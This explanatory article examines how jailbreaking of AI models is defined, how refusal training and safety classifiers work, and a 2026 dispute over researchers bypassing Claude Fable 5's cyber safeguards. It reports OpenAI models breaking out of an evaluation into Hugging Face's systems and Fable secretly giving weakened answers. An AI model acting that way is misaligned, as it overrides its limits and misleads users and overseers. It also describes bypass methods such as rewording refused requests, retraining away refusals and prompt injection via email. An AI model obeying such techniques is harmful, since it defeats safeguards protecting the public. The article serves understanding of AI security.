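# What counts as jailbreaking an AI model, and whether removing refusals reveals or creates capabilities

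## What a refusing model consists of

Jailbreaking an AI model means getting it to do something its developer has tried to stop it from doing. The models are mostly large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, and a user usually encounters the developer's restrictions when the model refuses a request. In common usage, jailbreaking covers both rewording a request until the model answers and downloading a model and retraining it until it stops refusing. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a post by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, describes jailbreaks in passing as "techniques that bypass a model's safeguards". That description leaves open what a safeguard is and where it sits, and a modern AI product has several safeguards in different places.

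A second disagreement underlies the one about the word "jailbreaking". When a model that used to refuse begins to answer, some people conclude that it had the knowledge all along, and others doubt that this follows. Describing the parts of the system makes both disagreements much easier to follow.

### How training produces a refusal

A language model is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. The function takes in text, split into words and pieces of words called tokens, and returns a probability for every token that could come next. A program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the function again. The model's entire output is generated this way, including refusals.

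Pretraining gives the weights their first useful values. The developer runs the model over text and, at each position, computes a penalty, −log p(actual next token | preceding tokens), which is large when the model gave the true next token a low probability. The training procedure shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. A model can predict the next line of a chemistry textbook more easily if its weights encode some chemistry, so it acquires most of its factual knowledge during pretraining. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the technical document that accompanied their release in September, lists the training data as public internet text, public and private datasets, and synthetic data generated by other models, all of it cleaned and filtered. Developers can also filter out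 hazardous documents before training as a safeguard.

Pretraining produces a base model, and the only thing a base model does reliably is continue text. Given a question, it may answer, or it may write five more questions, as if continuing an exam paper. It refuses only when a refusal is a likely continuation of the text.

Assistant training turns the base model into something that answers people. Developers typically begin with example conversations and apply the same penalty as before, but only to the assistant's side of the exchange. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes replies, a human rater or an automatic check scores them, and the update makes high-scoring replies more probable. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an account of an international expert review, improvements in AI capabilities increasingly come from "post-training", the umbrella term for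 everything after pretraining. Assistant training may therefore change more than the model's manners, giving it skills that the base model lacked or could use only clumsily.

Refusal training uses the same methods with a different goal. *SoK* (2025), a survey of attacks on language models and defences against them, lists the usual methods as example refusals, worked reasoning about whether a request is safe, and adversarial training, in which developers generate new attacks and train the model to withstand them. It also lists unlearning, which is meant to delete particular knowledge rather than make the model decline. Too much refusal training makes the model refuse harmless requests, which developers call over-refusal. Developers also mix refusal training with assistant training more than the order here suggests.

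Each training stage adjusts the same set of weights, but in a different direction. Ordinarily no stage has weights of its own, so a finished model does not store its refusals and its knowledge of chemistry in separate files. Pretraining turns random weights into ones that predict text well. Assistant training favours replies that score well, and refusal training makes the model less likely to comply with certain requests and more likely to decline them, though it may still comply. Anthropic's own tests found that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, which is the kind of result one gets when refusal is a matter of probability. Rewarding a model for declining also does not, by itself, test whether it could still have written the answer.

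### Versions of a model

Developers keep helpful-only versions of their models, which are trained to assist people but not to refuse. They use these mainly for internal testing, where refusals would hide what the model can do. The September card mentions a helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic ran on a test of automated influence campaigns. It scored in the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation, but the company called the result inconclusive, partly because the targets were simulated people. Outside evaluators also sometimes receive a version without what Anthropic calls harmlessness training.

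A helpful-only model has different weights from the released one. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, by contrast, have identical weights, but Anthropic puts stricter safeguards around Fable, which anyone can use, than around Mythos, which only vetted customers can reach directly. The card describes Mythos 5.1 as having "more permissive safeguards" in one place and none in another. The card also reports that Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding and computer-use requests about as often as other recent Claude models, which would be unlikely if it had no safeguards of any kind. "No safeguards" probably refers to the extra barriers around Fable, while the refusal training stays in the weights that both models share. This ambiguity is common, and it matters whenever someone claims to have used a model "without safeguards".

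An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, run and alter. The download includes the model's refusal training but not any safeguards the developer had placed around it. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index of how well models refuse harmful requests. The company tests closed models through their developers' own services and runs open-weight models locally without safety classifiers, because that is how a motivated attacker would encounter each kind. The International AI Safety Report 2026 found that misuse of open-weight models is harder to prevent and trace, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*.

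### What surrounds the weights

Someone who uses a closed model through an app interacts with more than its weights. The company first adds a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the model reads before the user's message. These instructions change the model's behaviour without changing its weights. On Anthropic's claude.ai site, for example, the safety instructions in the system prompt improved Mythos 5.1's handling of harmful requests, both in single messages and over longer conversations.

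Safety classifiers are separate AI systems that check requests or answers and block some of them. An earlier Anthropic design had one classifier for the request and another for the answer. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the first with an "exchange classifier", which assesses the request and then checks the answer alongside it, a batch of tokens at a time. Some answers look harmless until they are read with the request. To save money, they also split the work into two stages. A cheap classifier screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to an expensive classifier. In one version, about 10% of traffic reached the second stage.

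The low-compute stage of their final system is a linear probe, a small formula applied to the main model's activations rather than to text. Activations are the intermediate numbers the model computes while processing an input, and unlike the weights, they are computed anew for each request. The probe takes a weighted sum of the activations and converts it into a probability that the exchange is harmful: p = σ(Wᵀψ + b), where ψ stands for the activations, W and b for values learned in the probe's own training, and σ for the function that does the conversion. When the researchers ran the whole system alongside live traffic, it flagged 0.05% of exchanges, against 0.38% for the earlier design. More than 1,700 hours of attempts to break it produced no single technique that drew out answers to all eight test questions in the detail an undefended model would give. Those questions concerned chemical,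 biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so the result does not cover harmful requests in general.

When a classifier blocked a request to Fable 5, the predecessor of Fable 5.1, a weaker model could answer instead. According to Anthropic's *System Card* for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June 2026), this depended on where the request came from. In the consumer apps, the latest Claude Opus model answered and the user saw a notice. Programmers who called the model directly got a block with a stated reason, unless they had opted in to the substitution. Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) reported the company's early figure that at least 95% of Fable sessions ran on Fable's responses alone.

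Account controls determine who gets which configuration. Mythos 5.1's looser biology safeguards are open only to people and organisations that pass a verification programme. Monitoring looks for misuse during or after a conversation. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes one method, in which Claude receives a short extra instruction after each response and assesses whether the request was potentially harmful, what kind of harm it involved, how urgently a human should review the conversation, and whether the model refused. On Fable 5 this caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with false alarms on 1%. Other monitoring works across requests, since an attacker can divide a job into pieces that each look harmless. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity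 without retaining your data* (2026) describes one such system for business customers.

Developers use several layers of safeguards because each layer sometimes fails. The International AI Safety Report (2025) calls this strategy defence-in-depth and describes developers combining safeguards in training, in deployment and in monitoring afterwards. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an outside survey of current practice, divides safeguards in much the same way, into those that act on the model (data filtering and post-training) and those that act on its deployment (monitoring and access control).

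### One request, three places to stop it

Suppose a user of a chat app asks for a working attack on a particular piece of software. The app combines the system prompt, the earlier conversation and the new message into one text. Before the main model starts writing, a classifier scores the request, and if the score passes a threshold, the request is blocked or sent to the weaker model. Otherwise the main model begins its reply, and its refusal training may well make a polite refusal the most probable opening. If the model complies instead, a second classifier checks the answer as it is generated and can cut it off partway.

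A refusal by the model and a block by a classifier can look much alike to the user. Anthropic says users experience the deliberately overcautious setting of its classifiers as "a model refusing", although the model has not refused. The difference matters a great deal to the question of hidden ability. If a classifier interrupts an answer, the model was already writing it, so the model could produce something of the kind, good or bad. If a classifier blocks the request, the user learns nothing about the model's ability, and the same weights may be answering the same question for a vetted customer. What the model would otherwise have written is a real puzzle only when the model itself declines.

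According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Fable 5 also briefly gave deliberately weakened help with building advanced AI systems when it debuted, without telling the user. During that period, a poor answer on the subject was no evidence of poor ability. Anthropic soon began openly handing these requests to an Opus model instead.

### Four acts under one name

The acts that people call jailbreaking touch different parts of this system.

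| Act | What changes | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting past a refusal | Only the wording of the input; weights and safeguards stay as they were | An ordinary account, or any running copy of the model |
| Modifying the weights | The learned numbers, through further training or direct editing | The weights themselves, or a service through which the developer lets customers train the model |
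| Using a version without some or all safeguards | Nothing in that version; the user has a different configuration or a different model | The developer's permission, or a leaked or stolen copy |
| Reading information from internal states | Nothing; someone measures activations while the model runs | The weights on one's own machines, or the developer's cooperation |

The third act is often entirely authorised. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says that the company's models were running with reduced safeguards, to allow full testing of cyber risks, when they broke out of an evaluation in 2026 and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A version without refusals also doesn't have to be specially made. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* points out that models still in development may not have finished their safety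 training. The fourth act differs from the others because it need not make the model produce any output, and developers do it themselves. One example is the linear probe. In another, Anthropic examined Mythos 5's internals while the model took reckless actions on a user's behalf, and found indications that it represented those actions as transgressive.

Some cases don't fit any row of the table. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes people who train a second model on the outputs of a protected one. The second model can gain the first one's abilities without its safeguards, even though nobody has altered the first model. Some of the useful outputs may also be answers that the first model doesn't refuse to give.

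One question is which of these acts should be called jailbreaking, and whether that depends on who gave permission or how much harm the result could do. The other is whether a model that answers once its refusal is removed, by whatever method, already had the ability to give that answer.

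## Competing definitions of jailbreaking

The word "jailbreaking" came to AI from smartphones. Ho explains in *Safeguarding AI against 'jailbreaks' and other prompt attacks* (Microsoft, December 2024) that it first described people customising a phone by breaking it out of the manufacturer's "jail" of restrictions. iPhone owners, for example, altered the software on their own phones to install apps that Apple had not approved but the hardware could already run.

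OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and people soon applied the word "jailbreaking" to talking a chatbot out of its rules. A well-known early example is a prompt called DAN, short for "Do Anything Now". *Explained*, Kumari's November 2026 article in Business Standard, still uses it to illustrate the idea. According to *SoK*, simple strategies such as role-play were enough to get past the safety policies of widely used models like GPT-3.5-Turbo. By 2023 researchers had also automated jailbreaking, for instance by having a second language model write and refine the prompts.

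Jailbreaking a phone and jailbreaking an AI model both involve a user getting past limits that a company set on its product. But a phone jailbreak changes the phone, whereas a cleverly worded request leaves the model unchanged. The model runs on the company's computers, the next user meets the same safeguards, and the same wording may fail on a second try because the model's output is partly random. Someone who downloads an open-weight model and retrains it until it stops refusing does something much closer to a phone jailbreak, because they alter their own copy. Several current definitions of AI jailbreaking nevertheless exclude this kind of retraining.

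The phone analogy also depends on the blocked function working once the restriction is gone. Microsoft makes a similar assumption in a June 2024 guide to jailbreaks, which uses a request for firebomb-building instructions as its example. According to the guide, most generative models have this knowledge built in, and filters and other techniques keep it from the user. That is plausible for firebombs, which are widely documented, but it doesn't follow that models have the knowledge needed for harder subjects.

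Techzine, a technology news site, says the comparison with phones fits only loosely and prefers the older image of breaking out of a cell. That image is also flawed, because it makes the model the escaping prisoner when the user is the one who gets around the restrictions. Techzine also noticed Anthropic replacing "jailbreak" with the softer "bypass" in the summer of 2026, although the company's framework for grading such incidents still uses "jailbreak" throughout.

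### What the current definitions cover

Anthropic's draft of that framework, published in July 2026, describes jailbreaks as "unusual ways of prompting an AI model to bypass its safeguards", which unblock behaviours the company seeks to prevent. The draft does not define "unusual", but the word presumably refers to wording that someone would choose only when trying to get around a safeguard. It can't simply mean rare, since the framework also covers techniques that are already public.

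Microsoft's guide first defines jailbreaking more broadly, as any technique that can cause guardrails (its word for safeguards) to fail. Read literally, that includes retraining the model. But Microsoft probably had prompts in mind, because the guide later describes jailbreaks as methods by which "an appropriately crafted input" gets past a guardrail, and it lists "model manipulation" as a separate technique that may accompany them.

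The definition from MITRE, a US non-profit, covers the widest range of methods. The *LLM Jailbreak* entry in ATLAS, MITRE's public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, covers getting a model to produce outputs that it "is intended to withhold", whether by prompting or "by modifying model weights or safety mechanisms". Someone who downloads a model and trains away its refusals has therefore jailbroken it by MITRE's definition but not by Anthropic's.

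MLCommons, an industry consortium that builds benchmarks, needed a measurable definition of jailbreaking. *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025), which introduces the consortium's jailbreak benchmark, starts from a draft update to the international standard ISO/IEC 22989. The draft describes jailbreaking as getting a system to do something "that its developers did not intend for it to do". That would cover a customer who persuades a bank's chatbot to write poetry. The paper narrows the definition to user input intended to get around safety constraints.

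It is also unclear whether an attempt must succeed to count as a jailbreak. Kumari calls a jailbreak an attempt to make a model ignore its safety rules, so failed attempts count. She also reports an Anthropic test with 10,000 "jailbreak prompts", in which adding classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. Nearly all of those prompts failed with the classifiers in place, so they were jailbreaks only if failed attempts count. A count of jailbreaks therefore means little unless readers know whether it includes failures.

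The definitions differ on four points.

| Definition | Means | What has to fail | Does the result have to be harmful? | Who does it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Unusual prompting | The model's safeguards | It has to be something the company seeks to prevent | Anyone, including invited testers |
| Microsoft | Any technique, later narrowed to crafted input | Any guardrail | No, but the consequences determine the severity | An authorised operator, or a third party who plants text |
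| MITRE | Prompting, or changing weights or safety mechanisms | Trained behaviour or guardrails | It has to be something the model should withhold | "Adversaries" |
| Goel and colleagues | Input from the user | Safety constraints | It has to be restricted behaviour | A user who intends it |
| *SoK* | A transformed prompt | The model's refusal | Yes | An attacker |

The definitions also differ in which safeguard failures they cover. Anthropic's safeguards include access controls and monitoring as well as refusal training and classifiers. If someone lied to get through the verification programme for Mythos 5.1 and then used its looser safeguards as any vetted customer would, an access control would have failed. Microsoft's opening sentence covers this case, but Anthropic's definition doesn't, because nobody prompted the model in an unusual way.

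"Harmful" can also cover a wide range of outcomes. Microsoft's examples of what a jailbreak can lead to include ransomware, intellectual property infringement, and making the system misbehave in a "newsworthy and screenshot-able way". A company may reasonably want to prevent all of these, while someone worried about weapons will care about only a few.

*AI jailbreak*, an IBM explainer by Krantz and Jonker, attributes jailbreaks to "hackers". In Microsoft's "classic" case, the jailbreaker is an authorised operator who wants more power over the system than it allows. On its own, the word "unauthorised" could mean either that someone lacks permission to use a system or that they lack permission to exceed its limits.

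### The formal definition

*SoK* expresses the prompt-only view of jailbreaking in symbols:

P_j = T(P_harm)

R_t = M_a(P_j)

Judge(R_t, P_harm) = true

P_harm is a harmful request that the model would normally refuse. T is the attacker's change to the wording, and P_j is the resulting jailbreak prompt. M_a is the model, treated as a function from prompts to responses; the subscript "a" stands for "aligned", meaning the developer has trained it to follow safety policies. R_t is the model's response to P_j. Judge is a test, often another language model, that takes the response and the original request and returns true or false. The jailbreak succeeds if the response fulfils the malicious intent of the original request.

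The judge sees the original harmful request (P_harm) rather than the reworded prompt (P_j) because the rewording may have hidden what the attacker wanted. If an attacker disguises a request for help making a weapon as a request for a story, a judge that saw only the disguised version might check whether the model wrote a good story.

M_a stays the same, so the formula doesn't cover changes to the weights. *SoK* explicitly assumes an attacker who cannot fine-tune the model (train it further), but it allows attackers who can read the weights and use them to search for an effective prompt. It also rules out pre-filling, in which someone supplies the opening words of the model's own reply. Pre-filling isn't quite a way of wording a request, and *SoK* groups it with fine-tuning as an external manipulation, but it alters no weights and could as easily be called a kind of prompting.

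The notation fits some of *SoK*'s material poorly. T turns one prompt into another without using the model's replies, but *SoK* also catalogues multi-turn attacks that adapt to those replies. One could treat the whole conversation as a single prompt, but then the transformation depends on the model under attack. The formula also has no separate term for classifiers. If a classifier deletes the model's harmful answer before the user sees it, the result depends on whether M_a stands for the model alone or the whole product.

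A single true or false also leaves out reliability. A model's replies vary from one run to the next, so an attacker could get a harmful answer once and never again. The non-profit FAR.AI uses a stricter rule in *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which calls an attack a universal jailbreak if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as chemical weapons or cybersecurity. In *SoK*'s notation, the same T has to make Judge(M_a(T(P)), P) true for over 75% of the requests P in that domain. By this rule, FAR.AI found 448 universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5, 249 on Gemini 3.1 Pro and none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Those totals would leave out a technique that worked on 70% of requests in every domain, even though it would concern most security teams.

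The judge can also be wrong. MLCommons set the thresholds of its original automatic evaluator to minimise how often it passed unsafe answers as safe. That is sensible for a safety test, but it probably makes such an evaluator count more harmless answers as unsafe.

### Jailbreaking and prompt injection

Prompt injection means getting a system to follow instructions it should not follow by placing them in the text it reads. People often confuse it with jailbreaking, and the sources disagree on how the two are related. 0DIN's *Quantifying the Unruly*, which presents a scoring system for jailbreak methods, treats the terms as synonyms. Krantz and Jonker list prompt injection as one technique for jailbreaking, while Goel and colleagues treat jailbreaking as a special case of prompt injection. Microsoft took two positions within six months. Its June 2024 guide counts indirect prompt injection,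 where the instructions arrive in a document or email, as a family of jailbreaks. In December, Ho used "jailbreak" only for direct attacks by a user and "prompt attacks" for both direct and indirect attacks.

It makes sense to distinguish jailbreaking from prompt injection by who wrote the instructions and whose limits or interests they override. In a prompt injection, for example, a user might ask an AI assistant to summarise their inbox, and one email might contain hidden instructions to send confidential files to a stranger. If the assistant obeys, the user is the victim and has not tried to get around any limit. Sending files may be allowed when the user asks for it, but here the assistant has mistaken a stranger's text for the user's instruction. In a jailbreak, the user writes the text to get around a limit that the developer set.

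Jailbreaking and prompt injection may exploit the same weakness, which is a good reason not to separate them too firmly. A language model receives everything as one stream of text, with tags marking which parts come from the developer, the user or the model's own reasoning. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI security, discusses research by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell on how well models respect those tags. They found that the style of a passage strongly affects which source a model attributes it to. When they rewrote attack text to look less like the privileged parts of the stream, average attack success fell from 61% to 10%, although a human reader would have understood both versions to mean the same thing. This problem, which they call "role confusion", can make a model treat a stranger's email as an instruction, or a user's text as its own reasoning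 about what the rules allow.

This is a strong reason to study the two together, and a model that could reliably tell who wrote what would probably be harder to attack in either way. But the acts are still different, and different people are responsible for them. Ho argues that indirect attacks are riskier because they can let an outsider reach privileged information, which a user jailbreaking a chatbot on their own account usually can't do.

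Some cases are both jailbreaks and prompt injections. If text planted in a document causes an assistant to write malware, Microsoft's guide would class the result as a jailbreak. Goel and colleagues would not, since the user didn't write the text. "A jailbreak carried out by prompt injection" seems the most accurate description.

### Hard cases

Some definitions of jailbreaking require a user to deliberately trick the safeguards. Under these definitions, a model that simply answers a dangerous request made in plain words has had a safeguard failure but hasn't been jailbroken. Anthropic treats such a case as an ordinary classifier mistake and reserves "jailbroken" for cases where users deliberately trick the classifiers. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* likewise refers to "deliberate efforts by users". The MLCommons benchmark measures how often a model responds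 safely to plain hazardous requests, then applies known jailbreak techniques and measures again. The Resilience Gap is the first rate minus the second. A model that is safe 90% of the time on plain requests and 70% under attack has a gap of 20 points, and its unsafe answers to plain requests lower its baseline grade instead. A model that is safe only half the time in both conditions has a gap of zero, so a small gap alone doesn't show that a model is safe.

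The formula is less clear on this case than it looks, because it requires only that the model would *normally* refuse the request. If a model refuses 19 times out of 20 and the user resends the same words until it answers, the judge returns true and the formula counts this as a successful jailbreak, even though T has changed nothing and few people would call asking again an "unusual" way of prompting.

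Whether extracting a system prompt counts as jailbreaking depends on the developer. Anthropic publishes Claude's system prompts and does not try to stop users from extracting them, so its framework excludes extraction techniques. MITRE lists the discovery of system information among an attacker's possible aims, and extraction would count as jailbreaking for a company that keeps its system prompt secret. The difference came up when a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have "liberated" Fable 5 and published what was allegedly its system prompt, along with screenshots of answers on sensitive topics. An Anthropic spokesperson disputed to SecurityWeek that the post demonstrated a jailbreak. Under Anthropic's definition, only the screenshots could be evidence of one.

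A model may also drop its refusal and then give a confident answer that is wrong. Microsoft's definition would count this as a jailbreak because a guardrail has failed. *SoK*'s formula leaves the decision to a judge, and a judge without expertise may accept any answer that reads like compliance. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about testing the safeguards of leading models, Davies requires a universal jailbreak to draw out harmful and accurate information consistently, so a single toxic remark doesn't count. Anthropic's framework would still call the useless answer a jailbreak but give it the lowest severity rating. Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* that the industry's Frontier Model Forum has since proposed a scale that also grades capability gain. Separating the question of whether something is a jailbreak from how severe it is seems right, because a useless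 answer is good evidence that the refusal has gone but doesn't show that the model knows the subject.

Authorised testers are easier to classify. Anthropic invites security researchers to submit potential jailbreaks of Fable 5 through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, and uses the same word for what criminals find. MITRE's "adversaries" and IBM's "hackers", taken literally, would exclude these researchers, but a test is worthless unless the tester does what an attacker would do. The case is different for a tester who receives a version with the safeguards already removed, because there are none left to get past.

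The hardest case is a harmless request that a safeguard wrongly blocks. Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's classifiers to block some requests it considers benign so that fewer dangerous ones get through. This "safety margin" can include ordinary debugging. A programmer whose request for help with a bug is blocked might reword it and get the help. *SoK*'s formula excludes this because the request was never harmful. Microsoft's definition includes it because a guardrail failed. MITRE's definition depends on whether the developer intended to withhold the answer, which is unclear here because Anthropic chose to block such requests but says it would prefer to allow them. The case meets only half of Anthropic's own definition, because the programmer has bypassed a safeguard but has not unblocked anything the company seeks to prevent.

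## Whether a harmless bypass is a jailbreak: the Claude Fable 5 dispute

In June 2026, a disagreement over a case much like that programmer's led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 from every customer for almost three weeks. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to get the model to identify security flaws it otherwise refused to look for, and the US government responded with an export-control order. Anthropic and several security professionals objected that the result was harmless. Whether it was also a jailbreak depends on whether the term covers bypasses that produce nothing dangerous.

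### From launch to suspension

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. They were the same model, but Mythos had fewer safeguards. Fable was for general use, while Mythos went to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, a defensive cybersecurity programme. Anthropic described Mythos as better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Only the safeguards kept Fable's users from using the same abilities. Anthropic had doubled the number of staff working on those safeguards in the month before launch.

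Shortly after the launch, the hacker Pliny the Liberator claimed to have used several AI agents to prompt Fable and draw out useful information on cybersecurity, chemistry, psychological manipulation and explosives, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. Anthropic examined the examples and replied that some of the outputs had not come from Fable and that the rest was general information already in public sources. Anthropic's first point is plausible, because blocked requests went to the weaker Opus 4.8, whose answers could easily end up in a screenshot.

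Anthropic also told SecurityWeek that Pliny's approach got the model to continue despite its conversational refusals, that this is possible with nearly all large language models, and that the separate classifiers had kept working. The company said a true jailbreak would have to get past the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like bioweapons development or a sophisticated cyberattack.

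The government acted on a different report, from Amazon. At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a directive that barred all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from both models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published the same day, Anthropic complained that the directive gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a jailbreak.

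On 26 June the government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

### What the Amazon researchers did

The fullest outside description of the Amazon report comes from Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty (a scheme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws) and now runs the company Luta Security. Anthropic showed her the report privately and asked for her opinion, and she described it in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. She believed she was the only outside expert who had read it.

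By her account, the researchers took open-source code with known vulnerabilities and new code in which they had planted others. They asked Fable 5, Mythos and Opus to review the code for security issues, and Fable refused. They then asked the models to fix the code, and took several manual steps to turn the output into scripts for testing the patches.

Anthropic gave a slightly more worrying description. It said the method had led Fable to identify a number of vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Both descriptions may be accurate, because a good test of a patch triggers the flaw in the old code but not in the new code, so it often contains a small demonstration of the attack. It isn't clear whether the exploit code Anthropic mentions was one of the test scripts Moussouris saw.

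The case shows that Fable already had the hidden ability to find these flaws, because it found them as soon as the researchers changed their wording, while its weights and safeguards stayed the same.

### The case for the order and the case against it

The letter gave no reasons, so the officials' thinking is known mainly through Anthropic, which understood them to believe that someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards. On the plainest reading they were right, because Fable refused to look for security flaws when asked directly but found them when the researchers asked for something else. Anthropic had told the public that the safeguards were in place, and another company got past them within days.

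Officials also had reason to worry about what else a bypass might allow. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* repeats a claim that the US National Security Agency used Mythos to break into classified systems in hours rather than weeks, although Techzine thought the resulting fears unjustified. If the claim is even roughly true, the abilities behind Fable's safeguards were very serious. A test on known and planted flaws shows that the safeguards can be bypassed, but gives little indication of how much an attacker could achieve by using the same technique on a bank's software, for example. Nobody could have been sure of that three days after launch. Suspending access while someone found out is defensible, though a narrower measure might have done as well.

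Moussouris thought the whole description was wrong and there had been no bypass. People who defend software repeatedly find flaws, fix them and test the fixes. A model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, so any request to fix code is also a request to find what is wrong with it. She thought the prompts worked because they were defensive requests, and that no developer could remove the behaviour without making the model worse at repairing software. She added that foreign and open-weight models, which US export controls can't reach, would match Fable and Mythos within months.

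Moussouris had also seen a similar mistake in 2013, when the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on export controls, added "intrusion software" to its list in language so broad that it covered reporting vulnerabilities and responding to attacks. She spent years on the US technical group that eventually won exemptions. Other security professionals joined her in an open letter asking the Commerce Secretary to lift the Fable controls, though she said they had not read the Amazon report.

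Events have partly tested Moussouris's argument. She wrote that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed", and Anthropic then trained a new classifier that, by its own figures, blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The company also admitted that the classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Moussouris had predicted that the people doing this work would bear the burden.

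Her strongest point is about the request, but it doesn't address the researchers' purpose. They asked for a fix after Fable had refused a review, apparently to test whether the refusal would hold. A programmer could type the same words without thinking about safeguards. Under a definition that depends on the user's intention, such as the one from Goel and colleagues, the researchers' request would be a jailbreak but the programmer's would not. Anthropic's July definition, which refers to "unusual" prompting, fits the Amazon case badly because people routinely ask coding models to fix code.

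### Whether weaker models could do the same

Anthropic's main evidence that the bypass was harmless is a test it ran on other models. The company reported that many less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities as Fable. It also said that all eight models it tested on the single exploit demonstration, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce it.

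Anthropic said that every model tested could write the demonstration, but only that "many" could identify the vulnerabilities, so some may have failed. It also didn't report the number of attempts, the success rates or how much help the weaker models received. The amount of help matters because finding a flaw in a large body of code is much harder than confirming one in a file that somebody has already pointed to.

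Even a flawless version of this test would show only whether other models can produce the outputs in the Amazon report, which came from vulnerabilities the researchers already knew about. If weaker models can find those vulnerabilities too, the report gave an attacker nothing new, but we still don't know what the technique would have drawn out of Fable on a harder target, where the weaker models would have failed. Anthropic's statement that the technique "did not expose any unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities" is therefore well supported for the outputs in the report, but less so for what the technique could do on harder targets.

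Anthropic also had a great deal of money at stake. It had just lost its newest product, and its best available argument in the dispute was that the bypass was trivial. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) describe this conflict of interest as a general problem in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*. They write that developers grade the jailbreaks of their own models, often by rubrics that outsiders cannot see, and have an incentive to understate severity because they like to advertise that their models withstand testing.

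Still, the claim that other models could produce the reported outputs is probably true. Anthropic reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government, both of which could have objected to an inaccurate summary. GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 belong to other companies, so anyone with the Amazon report could repeat that part of the test. Moussouris read the report and also thought the behaviour was ordinary, although Anthropic had chosen her to read it.

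### The safety margin and three kinds of jailbreak

Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin. This explains why Fable at first refused to produce outputs that seem so ordinary.

A classifier will misjudge some requests near its line between allowed and blocked. If the line sat exactly where harm begins, even a slight misjudgement could let a harmful request through. Anthropic therefore sets the line well short of that point, which means blocking some harmless requests too, and it made this safety margin much wider for Fable than for any earlier model.

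Anthropic's later account of the cyber classifiers gives the territory more detail. The company divides requests into four categories:

| Category | Examples | What Fable's classifiers are meant to do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, writing malware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Developing exploits, penetration testing, finding flaws that other models can't easily find | Block, until Anthropic can better limit access to known legitimate users |
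| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as part of the safety margin |
| Benign use | Debugging, secure coding, fixing simple or already identified flaws | Allow, with some mistaken blocks |

"Dual use" means useful to both attackers and defenders. The line between the second and third categories depends on what other models can do, so Anthropic had built a comparison with rival products into the safeguard as well as into its judgement of bypasses.

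Anthropic's post of 30 June describes three kinds of jailbreak, which differ in what they unblock. A minor jailbreak unblocks requests in the safety margin, or sometimes requests whose harmfulness is ambiguous, but none of the behaviour that the safeguards exist to prevent. A narrow harmful jailbreak unblocks some specific harmful behaviour and little else, which usually limits its severity. A universal jailbreak is the most worrying kind, because one technique unblocks a wide range of harmful behaviours and the attacker doesn't need a new one for each step of an attack.

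Anthropic placed the jailbreaks of Fable reported so far in the minor category. This fits the table well for the vulnerabilities that Amazon's researchers found, which were low-risk dual use because other models could find them. The exploit demonstration is harder to classify because Anthropic lists exploit development as high-risk dual use and says that it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. At least one of the outputs therefore arguably came from beyond the margin. Anthropic didn't contradict itself, since its definition of a minor jailbreak allows ambiguous cases, but calling that output "routine defensive cybersecurity work" is generous.

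This post conflicts more awkwardly with what Anthropic had told SecurityWeek about Pliny. In June the company held that a true jailbreak must give meaningful help with something dangerous, but by the end of the month it had a category of jailbreaks that, by definition, give no such help. If the "jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported so far" include Pliny's, Anthropic changed its mind about that case. If they include only cases like Amazon's, the company was calling one harmless bypass a jailbreak but not another.

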